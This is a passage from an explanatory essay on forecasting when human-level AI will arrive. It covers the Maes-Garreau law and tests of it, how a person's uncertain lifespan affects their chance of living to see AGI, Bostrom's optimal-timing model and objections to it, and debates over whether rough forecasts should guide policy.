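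Long-range forecasting is therefore possible for some questions, but Tetlock and colleagues admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They chose events that happen slowly and rarely. They also found that the nuclear specialists scored better than the others because they had thought nuclear war less likely, and none happened. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else. Forecasts of HLMI have the same problem, because each year without it improves the record of people who said it was far away, even if it arrives the next year.

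Extending a trend also becomes less reliable with distance, and here researchers have measured how fast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, a 2015 study of technology trends, the average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/*m*,

where τ is the number of years ahead and *m* the number of past years used to estimate the trend. With *m* = 5, this comes to 2.8 for a forecast two years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error, which is the square root, is about six times as large. The formula covers only uncertainty about the trend, and not about how far it must go to reach HLMI.

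Recent misses are still a reason to consider earlier dates, but how much earlier depends on why the forecasts were wrong. In 2026, the LEAP experts' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050, 24 years away. If progress is twice as fast as they expect all the way to AGI, the wait falls to 12 years and the date moves to 2038. If a single improvement in training put AI two years ahead of their expectations, and progress then continues at the speed they expected, the date moves only to 2048. If the surprises are limited to work that a computer can check, the date may not need to move at all. The scores since 2022 are consistent with all three explanations.

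The next questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030 and will provide a longer-term test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

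## Do people predict AI just in time for themselves?

Wishful thinking can also bias forecasts. Many people suspect that those who predict human-level AI hope it will save them from death, perhaps by curing aging or by letting them live on as software, and so pick a date early enough to benefit. If so, their dates would depend on when they were born rather than on how AI is progressing.

### The talk in Linz

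The idea goes back to Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, where some of her colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers, or "upload" them. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the roboticist Rodney Brooks's account of a talk she gave in 1993 at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. By Brooks's account, the years matched for every predictor.

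Nobody can check this story, though it would be striking evidence if true. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote in 2007 that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The festival's program describes a different talk by her, *Building Artificial Creatures* (Maes, 1993), which was about artificial animals. She may have given both talks or changed her subject, but the story depends on Brooks's memory.

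Some AI researchers had a motive to predict that AI would arrive in their lifetimes. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky wrote that people would eventually replace their brains and decide how long to live, "with the option of immortality". But the range he remembered agreeing on with McCarthy, from four to four hundred years, doesn't look like a forecast timed for his own benefit.

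The journalist Joel Garreau noticed a similar hope while writing his book *Radical Evolution* and extended the idea to other technologies. Kelly combined the two observations into a law in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. The "point" is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. According to the law, favorable predictions about future technology mostly fall before that point.

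Kelly's own evidence for the law is weak. He collected predictions of the singularity, the arrival of superhuman AI and the unimaginable changes that follow, and found that half of them, rather than most, fell within the predictor's life. Even that figure depends on his assumption that everyone lives to 100. He also offered an explanation unrelated to hope, that people struggle to imagine the world after their deaths and so place future events in the period they can picture. As an example, he pointed out that forecasters expected several upheavals around 2040, when most baby boomers would be dead. These included a peak in the world's population, which nobody expected to bring immortality.

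### Before death, or just before it

People use the name "Maes-Garreau law" for two different claims. Kelly's weaker claim is that the predicted date falls within the predictor's lifetime. The stronger claim, which Maes reportedly found to be true, is that the date falls near the end of it.

Young people can hardly avoid satisfying the weak version. For example, a young person who expects to live to 80 satisfies it by predicting human-level AI in 30 years, the median wait in the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied.

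| Age when predicting | When AI arrives | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 years before death | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 50 | In the year of death | Fits | Fits |
| 70 | 20 years after death | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

All three made the same forecast without considering their own age. Anyone under 50 who gives the typical answer automatically fits the weak version, and the 50-year-old even appears to fit the strong version perfectly. This may explain a faint pattern Armstrong saw in the real data, where people aged about 50 seemed slightly more likely than others to predict AI just within their lifetimes.

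When someone has made several predictions, it is also easy to pick one that fits the pattern. In 1962, I. J. Good, who was born in 1916, gave a date of 1978, when he would be 61. In 1970 he gave a date of 1994, when he would be 77. Someone who quoted only the later prediction could present him as a clear example of the pattern.

### Counting the predictions

Kaj Sotala tested both versions, and Armstrong reported the results in a 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*. Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80. Of the 65 predictions he started with, 31 had AI arriving within the predictor's lifetime. Some people had made several predictions, so he then kept only the earliest from each person. That left 46 predictions, 19 of which had AI arriving within the predictor's lifetime.

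These predictions don't fit the law if it requires most predictions to fall within the predictor's lifetime. But the selection was biased against the law. Sotala included predictions by people of unknown age if the date was so late that they would obviously be dead, and there was no similar way to include early dates from such people.

To test the strong version, he calculated the gap between the predicted date and the expected year of death for 37 people. He treated anyone already over 80 as having reached the end of their life. If people predicted AI just in time for themselves, most of the gaps would be close to zero.

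| Predicted arrival of AI | People |
|---|---|
| More than 16 years before expected death | 8 |
| 6 to 16 years before | 7 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 16 years after | 4 |
| More than 16 years after | 12 |

Only six people (16%) predicted AI would arrive within five years of their expected death, fewer than put it 6 to 16 years before. Twelve put it more than 16 years after their expected death, including one who put it 184 years after. Armstrong and Sotala later published a version with 55 predictions, 12 of which (22%) fell within the five-year window.

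The published test may have been slightly unfair to Maes, who had compared the predicted dates with people's seventieth birthdays. In Sotala's list, eight dates fall roughly when the predictor would be between 65 and 75, compared with four in the eleven years before that and five in the eleven years after. This is the best support for the strong version in the data, but it is weak. If 17 dates fell into those three periods at random, at least eight would land in the middle one about one time in six.

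A reader asked Sotala how many predictions would fall within the predictor's lifetime if someone paired the predicted dates and predictors' ages at random. This is the right comparison because people live for decades and tend to predict AI within decades, so many predictions would fall within a lifetime even if the law were false. Sotala thought the real data looked roughly like random pairing.

### Age and waiting time

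A simpler test is whether older people expect AI sooner. Under the strong version, a 70-year-old who expects to live to 80 should predict AI in about ten years, and a 30-year-old with the same expectation should predict it in about fifty. Each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be strongly negative, and exactly −1 if everyone followed the rule perfectly. The weak version should also produce a negative correlation if it reflects hope, since older people would have fewer years in which to place their predictions.

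AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between people's ages and their predicted waiting times for AI in a later version of the same collection. Older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in waiting times.

This rules out the claim that forecasters in general predict AI just in time to save themselves, though a minority might. Suppose ages typically differ from the average by 13 years and waiting times by 26. If everyone loosely followed the strong version, the correlation would be about −0.5. If only one in five did, it would be about −0.1, and chance could easily hide a correlation that weak in a sample of sixty predictions.

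The result also counts against a rival theory about motives. Armstrong and Sotala describe the suspicion that people predict AI in 15 to 25 years to get credit for working on something important without being proved wrong during their careers. If people were timing their predictions around retirement, a 60-year-old could safely say ten years while a 30-year-old would need to say forty, so predicted waits would again shrink with age. Perhaps twenty years feels safe to everyone because few people will remember the prediction by then, but a test based on age can't detect that.

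### What these tests could miss

People who expect human-level AI to be far off have less reason to publish a date, so public predictions will tend to fall within the forecaster's lifetime even if fear of dying doesn't influence anyone's forecast.

The predicted dates are also too rough for a five-year window, since Armstrong's reading of a vague phrase could move a date by fifty years, and errors that large would hide a real cluster. Assuming that everyone dies at 80 adds more noise. That assumption may be wrong for the most relevant people, since anyone who hopes technology will save them probably also expects medicine to keep them alive past 80.

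AI Impacts acknowledges that another influence could be hiding the effect. For example, older researchers who remember the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s may have become more cautious, which would lengthen the waits they predict and cancel out any tendency to predict AI within their own lifetimes.

The most serious limitation is that wishful thinking doesn't have to depend on age. Suppose everyone who wants to see human-level AI takes a third off their estimate. A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who would otherwise have said sixty years will both say forty. Both forecasts are badly biased, but the correlation with age is still zero. People might predict AI too early because they are curious, own shares in an AI company, or have a sick child. AI Impacts treats the failure of the law as evidence against wishful thinking in general, which is fair only for wishes that depend on the forecaster's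 own lifespan.

AI Impacts also suggests that the law may hold for uploading and the singularity, even though it seems to fail for human-level AI. That makes sense, because a machine that can do every job doesn't by itself keep anyone alive. Maes's colleagues connected human-level AI to their own survival by assuming that superhuman AI would quickly invent uploading. So her lost data may have shown a real pattern among a few enthusiasts, but one that doesn't extend to other forecasters.

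### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid part of the selection problem because the researchers running them choose whom to ask. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. They checked whether various characteristics of 289 respondents predicted the year in which each gave human-level AI a 50% chance, using years since first degree as a stand-in for age. Older researchers gave slightly earlier dates, but the difference was within statistical noise.

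Zhang and colleagues also ran what amounts to a test, proposed earlier by AI Impacts, of wishful thinking at any age. If hope drives forecasts, people who expect AI to be good for humanity should expect it sooner. The researchers found almost no relationship between the two.

These results are weaker than they sound. Hardly anything in the study predicted people's dates, and Zhang and colleagues warn that even the effects that looked significant, such as having studied in Asia, would not remain significant after correcting for the number of things they tested. In data this noisy, a modest effect of age or hope could easily go unnoticed.

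Newer surveys add little evidence. AI Impacts doesn't ask respondents their age, but it does ask how long they have worked in their area of AI. In its 2022 data, experience had little or no correlation with the date given for HLMI. The more experienced researchers leaned slightly toward later dates, the opposite of what the law implies.

Changes over time are more informative, because a person's expected year of death barely moves from one survey to the next. Zhang and colleagues identified 49 respondents who had also answered AI Impacts' survey in 2016. Over about three years, the group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but people who timed their forecasts to their own lifespans should not have moved the date back 14 years. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' forecasts moved 13 years earlier, which changes in their life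 expectancy can't explain.

Fear of death is also a poor explanation for the earliest current forecasts. The people at the 2026 summit on existential safety, whose median year was 2033, mostly work on the risk that AI will kill everyone. They may have other motives, such as wanting their work to be urgent, but they are unlikely to have chosen 2033 because they hoped AI would save them from dying.

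### What a motive can and can't show

A forecast can be true even if the forecaster is plainly hoping for immortality, just as people who want to recover from an illness often do. A motive is a reason to check someone's claim, and how much it matters depends on whether anyone else can check the claim.

Suppose a disinterested expert would predict AI within twenty years 90% of the time if it were coming by then, and 30% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the prediction should triple a listener's odds that AI will arrive by then. An expert who longs for AI might make the same prediction 90% of the time in either case. That prediction carries no information, so the listener's odds shouldn't rise. They shouldn't fall either, because the expert's longing doesn't affect when AI arrives.

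If a forecaster gives an argument, people can judge the argument instead of the forecaster's motives. For example, they can check how fast time horizons have grown without knowing the ages of METR's employees. Motives matter more where a forecast depends on judgment, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland's choice of how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. With a published model, critics can see how much such a choice matters by trying other numbers.

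The same standard applies to people who give late dates or say AI will never come. They might want to keep their jobs, to avoid looking gullible, or to believe that human minds are special. When AI researchers rank jobs like their own among the hardest to automate, that could reflect expert knowledge or vanity. Brooks, whose account made Maes's talk famous, also uses his own lifetime as a boundary, marking some technologies in his *predictions scorecard* "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. He might prefer a world without those technologies, but that isn't a reason to reject his forecasts, just as a forecaster's being 65 isn't a reason to reject an early date.

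One reader of Armstrong's post concluded that all AI predictions were noise and that he should base no decisions on them. Another replied that someone who plans as though AI won't arrive is also relying on a forecast. A third said that people who stop trusting experts usually end up trusting their own unexamined guess, which is just as open to wishful thinking. He recommended widening the range of possible dates in both directions.

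## How does an uncertain lifespan enter the estimate?

A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old with the same evidence should give the same forecast for when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. But they should give very different answers about whether they will live to see it, because that depends on two uncertain dates, the arrival and their own death.

To find the chance of living to see it, take each future year, multiply the chance that human-level AI arrives in that year by the chance of being alive then, and add up the results:

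*P*(lives to see it) = Σ *f*(*t*) × *S*(*t*).

Here *f*(*t*) is the chance that human-level AI arrives in year *t*, and *S*(*t*), the survival probability, is the chance that the person is still alive in that year. Suppose human-level AI has a 30% chance of arriving in exactly 10 years, a 30% chance of arriving in exactly 40, and a 40% chance of never arriving. Someone with a 90% chance of living another 10 years and a 40% chance of living another 40 has a 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 39% chance of seeing it. The sum already accounts for the possibility that it never arrives, because the yearly chances add up to only 60%.

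### A simple case

The sum has a neat answer if both hazard rates are constant. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. The LEAP experts' answers from 2026 give an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a median wait of 24 years. Treat the 80% as the chance that it ever comes, and let *L* be a person's median remaining life in years. With constant hazards, the event with the shorter median wait is more likely to happen first, and the chance of living to see AGI is

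0.8 × *L* / (*L* + 24).

People often skip this step and simply assume they will die at a typical age. The table compares the two methods.

| Median remaining life | Date of death uncertain | Death in exactly that many years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 50% | 55% |
| 24 years | 40% | 40% |
| 15 years | 31% | 28% |

Ignoring the uncertainty makes the estimate too high for someone with about 40 years left and too low for someone with about 15. If the first person died 20 years early, their chance of seeing AGI would fall by 20 percentage points, but living 20 years longer would raise it by only 11, because AGI will probably have arrived within 40 years if it is coming at all. The second person can't die more than about 15 years early but might live much longer.

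### Three ages

Real death rates rise steeply with age. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2023, a man's chance of dying within a year is 0.2% at age 30, 2.3% at 70 and 16% at 90. The next table keeps the same assumptions about AGI but replaces the constant death rate with these figures.

| Age now | Men, constant death rate | Men, fixed date of death | Men, life table | Women, life table |
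|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 54% | 62% | 58% | 61% |
| 50 | 46% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| 70 | 31% | 28% | 26% | 29% |

Compared with using realistic death rates, assuming a fixed date of death is too optimistic for men at all three ages, but only by two to four percentage points. The simple formula is too pessimistic at 30 and too optimistic at 70. It implies that a quarter of 70-year-old men will live to 100, but the share in the life table is 1.4%.

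The life table is only a starting point, because it assumes that death rates will stay at their 2023 level and doesn't account for a particular person's health. Online calculators are less useful because the sum requires a survival probability for every year. They usually give only an average remaining lifespan, and perhaps a median and quartiles (Social Security Administration, 2016).

The arrival of AGI doesn't have a constant hazard rate either. If we use the LEAP experts' quartile dates of 2039, 2050 and 2065 and spread the probability evenly between them, the men's figures become about 62%, 46% and 24%. The median date affects the estimate much more than the shape of the curve does, especially for older people. By the simple formula, halving the median wait for AGI to 12 years raises the chance from 31% to 44% for someone with 15 years left, and from 54% to 65% for someone with 51 years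 left.

These results are almost the same whether AGI arrives after 2100 or never arrives, because a man who is 30 now would be 104 in 2100. An adult estimating their own chance of living to see AGI can therefore ignore that question, which is one of the hardest about the forecast.

A person's chance of living to see human-level AI depends on how it is defined. The introductory website AISafety.info wrote that experts think human-level AI is "likely to arrive in your lifetime", citing the 2023 survey's median of 2047 for HLMI. A reader objected that the same survey gave 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), by which time most people alive today will be dead. Combining the survey's dates with the life table gives a 30-year-old man roughly a 60% chance of seeing HLMI and a 30% chance of seeing FAOL. For a 70-year-old man, the chances are about 35% and 12%. So the claim is fair for a young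 reader who has HLMI in mind, and wrong in the other three cases. AISafety.info added the FAOL result to its article but still considered the sentence true on the whole.

### When AI changes the odds of dying

Multiplying the two chances for each year assumes they are independent, meaning that knowing when AI arrives wouldn't change our estimate of whether the person is alive then. They are probably not quite independent. A world war could kill many people and also delay AI by decades. AI systems short of human level might cure diseases, or help someone make a biological weapon. An accurate sum uses, for each year, the chance that the person would be alive *if AI arrived that year*.

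In the earlier example, suppose that AI can arrive in 10 years only through a reckless race that carries a 10% risk of a war that kills the person. Their chance of being alive if AI arrives in 10 years falls from 90% to 81%, and their overall chance of seeing AI falls from 39% to about 36%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects any dramatic change in death rates as human-level AI gets close to be an increase. Most people die of age-related and other medical problems, and new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world, while a new weapon can kill people without either step. This seems right for a short period, but if human-level AI is still 30 years away, medicine has plenty of time to improve first.

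AI's largest effect on lifespan comes after it arrives, when it might cure aging or kill everyone, and ordinary life tables may no longer apply. The estimate leaves this out because it covers only whether someone lives until AI arrives. A person whom AI kills that same day still counts as having lived to see it. Most people who ask the question presumably want to know whether they will be alive afterward.

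### A personal forecast from 2023

A pseudonymous forum user born in 2001 tried to answer this fuller question. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (2023) describes a computer simulation that plays out the author's future many times:

1. Until AGI arrives, the author faces the death rates in the US life table for men.
2. The date of AGI comes from a curve roughly fitted to forecasts on the website Metaculus, with a median of 2034.
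3. When AGI arrives, it either kills everyone or doesn't. The author's own estimate of this risk is high at first and falls the later AGI arrives.
4. If people survive, there is an 80% chance that they eventually solve aging, after an average of five more years. Until then, they keep dying at the usual rates.

| How it ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
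| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves aging | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before aging is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see aging solved | 43% |

The author therefore has a 90% chance of living to see AGI, which includes a more than 30% chance of dying from it. For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes are dying from AGI and having the option to live indefinitely.

These probabilities depend on rough guesses. The author chose the 80% "without much thinking about it" and calls the estimate of surviving AGI very rough. A second version of the model, meant to be more conventional, gives very different results. In it, AGI has a 15% chance of killing everyone if it arrives in 2023, falling to 1% by 2060, and most people have only a 1% to 4% risk of dying from it. The post's summary puts the dates in this version twice as far away as on Metaculus, but its list of assumptions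 puts them three times as far away, with a median of 2056. The second figure must be right, since tripling the 11 years from 2023 to 2034 gives 2056.

The dates are also more than three years old. With the dates LEAP experts gave in 2026, a man born in 2001 has about a 35% chance of dying without seeing AGI, instead of 10%.

A commenter called the five-year average for solving aging "an extremely wild claim", because researchers have barely managed to slow aging in parts of the body and must wait for people to age to test a treatment, even one designed by a very clever AI. This is a strong objection. Researchers might shorten the wait by using short-lived animals or measuring early signs of aging, but they would still need to find out whether a treatment is safe over decades.

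The objection matters most to older people. According to the life table, a man who is 33 when AGI arrives has an 84% chance of surviving a 30-year wait for treatment, so a long delay would reduce the author's hopes without ending them. A man who is 63 at that point has an 82% chance of surviving 10 years but only a 13% chance of surviving 30. A partial treatment could keep some people alive until a better one exists, but the model leaves this out.

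### Should anyone want it sooner?

The 2023 post argues against wanting AGI sooner, at least for its author, even though AI might arrive too late to save them. Speeding up AGI could reduce the author's 10% chance of dying before it arrives, but would probably increase their 35% chance of dying from it. The post recommends working on AI safety and living healthily, which the author guesses is worth about one percentage point.

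Bostrom's paper weighs the same two risks for everyone alive. It concerns superintelligence and deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then increase life expectancy as long as

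(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That number depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The second is that a year of life in the 33rd century is worth as much as next year. If people valued each year 3% less than the one before, the limit would fall to about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

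The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe from launching today, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

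or no wait at all if this is negative. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die in that year, each losing an 80% chance of a very long life, which also costs two points. The two effects are already almost equal, so the best wait is only eight months.

Bostrom points out that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young and healthy people if they care only about their own lives. Changing the death rate in his formula shows how far apart their preferred launch dates are, again assuming the risk falls by a tenth each year.

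| Remaining life expectancy | Best wait if the risk is 20% now | Best wait if the risk is 50% now |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years (a man of about 27) | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| 40 years (Bostrom's average) | 8 months | 9 years |
| 15 years (a man of about 70) | None | 2.5 years |

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it widely, because safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the system to study. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

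Critics object most to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom argues that it omits future generations and what living people want. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Haggstrom is 58, so by the model's logic he should be in more of a hurry than the average person, and his opposition shows that people care about more than the length of their own lives.

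In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly argues that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that wanting one's parents to live longer is a reason on the other side. That may be true of families, but it doesn't answer the wish for the world not to end, because nobody has a matching desire for it to end sooner.

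Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. Another commenter reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for everyone who comes later. In the example with a 20% risk, that moves the best launch date from eight months away to almost 11 years and cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. A small sacrifice allows a long delay because waiting reduces the life expectancy of people alive today only slightly at first.

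A third commenter noticed that the formula gives the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certainty of killing 97% of people. By that arithmetic, anyone who accepts the 97% risk in exchange for 1,400 years of life should also accept the certain deaths if the survivors get 1,400 years each. Most people would find that monstrous. Patients may consent to a dangerous operation for themselves, but not on behalf of eight billion other people.

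Other commenters complain that the paper doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough in treating aging would justify a much longer wait. If 30-year-olds already have a good chance of benefiting from ordinary medical progress, the case for hurrying is weaker than his main results suggest.

Bostrom's calculation survives these objections, but only as an account of what purely selfish people would want. That is still useful, because some of the people who control AI may be fairly selfish. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept bigger risks than would be sensible for humanity. Better safety techniques may then fail to make the world safer, because such people could respond by launching earlier.

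### Forecasters who won't be there

Mortality also affects how much a forecaster has to lose by being wrong. The LEAP question about AGI runs until 2100, and hardly anyone who answered it will be alive then. According to the life table, a 50-year-old man on the panel has a 71% chance of being alive in 2050, a 24% chance in 2065 and practically none in 2100. Even a 25-year-old man has less than a 2% chance of living to 2100.

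An uncertain lifespan gives forecasters less reason to work hard on being accurate, but it doesn't necessarily bias their answers. Suppose a forecaster cares only about scores they receive while alive, and the question is whether AGI will exist in 2050. They are about equally likely to die before then whether the answer turns out to be yes or no, so an honest probability is still their best answer.

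A question that closes as soon as AGI arrives can reward forecasters for giving a probability they don't believe. If a 50-year-old thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, the only result they can live to see is "yes", because "no" won't be official until they would be 124. Someone who cared only about their score would therefore answer 100%. Few people care only about their score, though, and a reputation for good judgment matters now as well as in 2100.

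Betting markets are poorly suited to forecasts of disaster, since nobody can collect on a correct prediction that AI will kill everyone. They also work badly for forecasts of very long lives. Some markets ask whether particular people, who were about 30 in 2023, will live to 100, 150, 200 or 1,000. According to the 2023 post, the prices are too low, because someone born around 1990 has a 24% chance of living past 1,000. A trader who agrees would have to wait almost a thousand years for the final payout, while one who disagrees could collect as soon as the person dies. A low price in such a market is therefore weak evidence that traders think the outcome is unlikely.

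Researchers can partly fix the incentives by adding questions that close soon. The Forecasting Research Institute does this by asking the LEAP panel about time horizons at the end of the year. It also repeats some long-range questions. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, and 74% of those who answered both times stayed within a point of their earlier forecast. Repeating a question can expose people who answer at random, but a panelist can still repeat a mistaken forecast for decades and die before anyone proves it wrong.

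## Is an unreliable forecast still worth acting on?

People have to choose careers, save for old age and pass laws before they know which forecasts of human-level machine intelligence are right. Some critics think the forecasts are too unreliable to use. Others reply that everyone relies on some forecast, whether or not they admit it.

### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case against such numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Their target is the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but parts of the argument also apply to arrival dates. They see only three ways to convince a skeptic that a probability is right:

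- **Past frequencies.** Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI.
- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress.
- **Forecasting skill.** Someone who calls elections correctly hasn't shown any skill at predicting something as different as extinction.

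Forecasting skill is also nearly impossible to measure for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet to tell the two apart reliably, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

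That last problem hardly affects arrival dates, where people disagree about probabilities like 40% and 60%. If events of some kind happen 60% of the time, a forecaster who says 60% has about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 40% after only 65 questions. But it is hard to find 65 questions that resemble the arrival of human-level AI. The other two objections apply in part. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious research projects, and Cotra built a model, but both comparisons are loose.

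Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough justification. They don't mind companies or individuals using forecasts privately, and they accept public forecasts of well-defined milestones. They agreed with the forecasting website Metaculus, which gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but they thought the forecast meant little for policy because the question measured this only by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

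One reader replied that uncertainty about the risk of extinction also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would probably increase that risk, but if nobody can estimate it, it is hard to see how they know.

In Cato Unbound, David Friedman says human-level AI could arrive "next week, next century or never" because it needs a program that nobody knows how to write, and programming sometimes advances suddenly. He points out that before AlphaGo became the world's strongest Go player, the consensus was that no program would beat a human champion for at least five to ten years.

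This is a good argument against confident dates, but not against probabilities, because someone can accept all three possibilities and still think one more likely than another. Friedman does so himself in the same 2018 essay when he calls human-level AI unlikely within the next decade or two, a forecast that someone planning for the 2030s could use.

### Every policy is a bet

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace defends using guesses. A government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. When there is no trustworthy model, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

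Rough guesses can also refute a confident claim. Grace's surveys show that some people who work in AI worry it could cause human extinction, which others used to deny. That is true however bad researchers may be at estimating the risk. Researchers in 2023 also disagreed so widely about when human-level AI would arrive that nobody can truthfully reassure the public that experts agree it is far off.

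Grace is right that doing nothing needs a justification too. But that doesn't make researchers' guesses accurate, and she sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She would rather people respond to them with urgent analysis than act on the exact numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the greater burden of proof. That seems fair for a law against training large models, but it doesn't apply to a student deciding what to study.

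### Acting without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks people should act without waiting for a clear warning. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), he begins with an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room. Those who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded 10% of the time.

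Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave. He predicts that AI will never have such an alarm, because people will be able to explain away every sign short of AGI itself. Even the people building a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. These examples are selective, since Simon and Newell expected progress sooner than it came.

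Grace (2021) replies that people rarely wait for an alarm before acting, and often ignore one when it sounds. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even while a fire alarm was sounding. People usually respond to danger gradually, as evidence builds up and a few of them risk embarrassment, and each person can choose when to act. Grace concedes that this may not happen fast enough. Events have partly supported both writers. By late 2026, nothing had settled how close human-level AI was, not even machines solving famous mathematical problems, but legislators had introduced a bill to pause advanced AI.

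In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have known that the first would be ready in six years. They don't claim to know when dangerous AI will arrive either, but they think humanity should react soon.

The case for acting soon still depends on a forecast, because it assumes at least some minimum probability that dangerous AI will arrive before a slower response is ready. If such AI were certain to be 500 years away, there would be no reason to react soon. For Yudkowsky and Soares that minimum is low, because they are also sure that such AI would be lethal. Someone who thought it had only a 5% chance of being lethal would need a probability of arrival about twenty times as high to justify the same response.

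Yudkowsky's essay borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. The astronomers in this example know the date, so a better comparison is a 20% chance of a landing within thirty years. Most people would presumably still want someone to start preparing. The argument therefore needs some forecast, but a very rough one is enough.

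### How good does the forecast have to be?

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and saves *L* if human-level AI arrives within a certain period, and let *p* be the probability that it does. The precaution is worth taking, on average, if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

| Precaution | Threshold | Average gain if *p* is 20% | Average gain if *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, saves 20 | 5% | 3 | 11 |
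| Costs 10, saves 25 | 40% | −5 | 5 |

If one forecaster gives human-level machine intelligence a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, both should take a precaution that requires few resources, but they should disagree about one that requires many. How precise a forecast needs to be therefore depends on the decision.

The rule also shows when a better forecast is worth paying for. Someone who thinks 20% and 60% are equally likely to be right would take the cheap precaution either way, so finding out which is right would be worth nothing. For the expensive precaution, their average of 40% is at the threshold. If they knew the right number first, they would skip the precaution at 20% and take it at 60%, for an expected gain of 5. Knowing the number is therefore worth 2.5 on average, a quarter of what the precaution costs.

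The savings are often harder to estimate than the date. If the cheap precaution might save between 2 and 100, its threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 1%.

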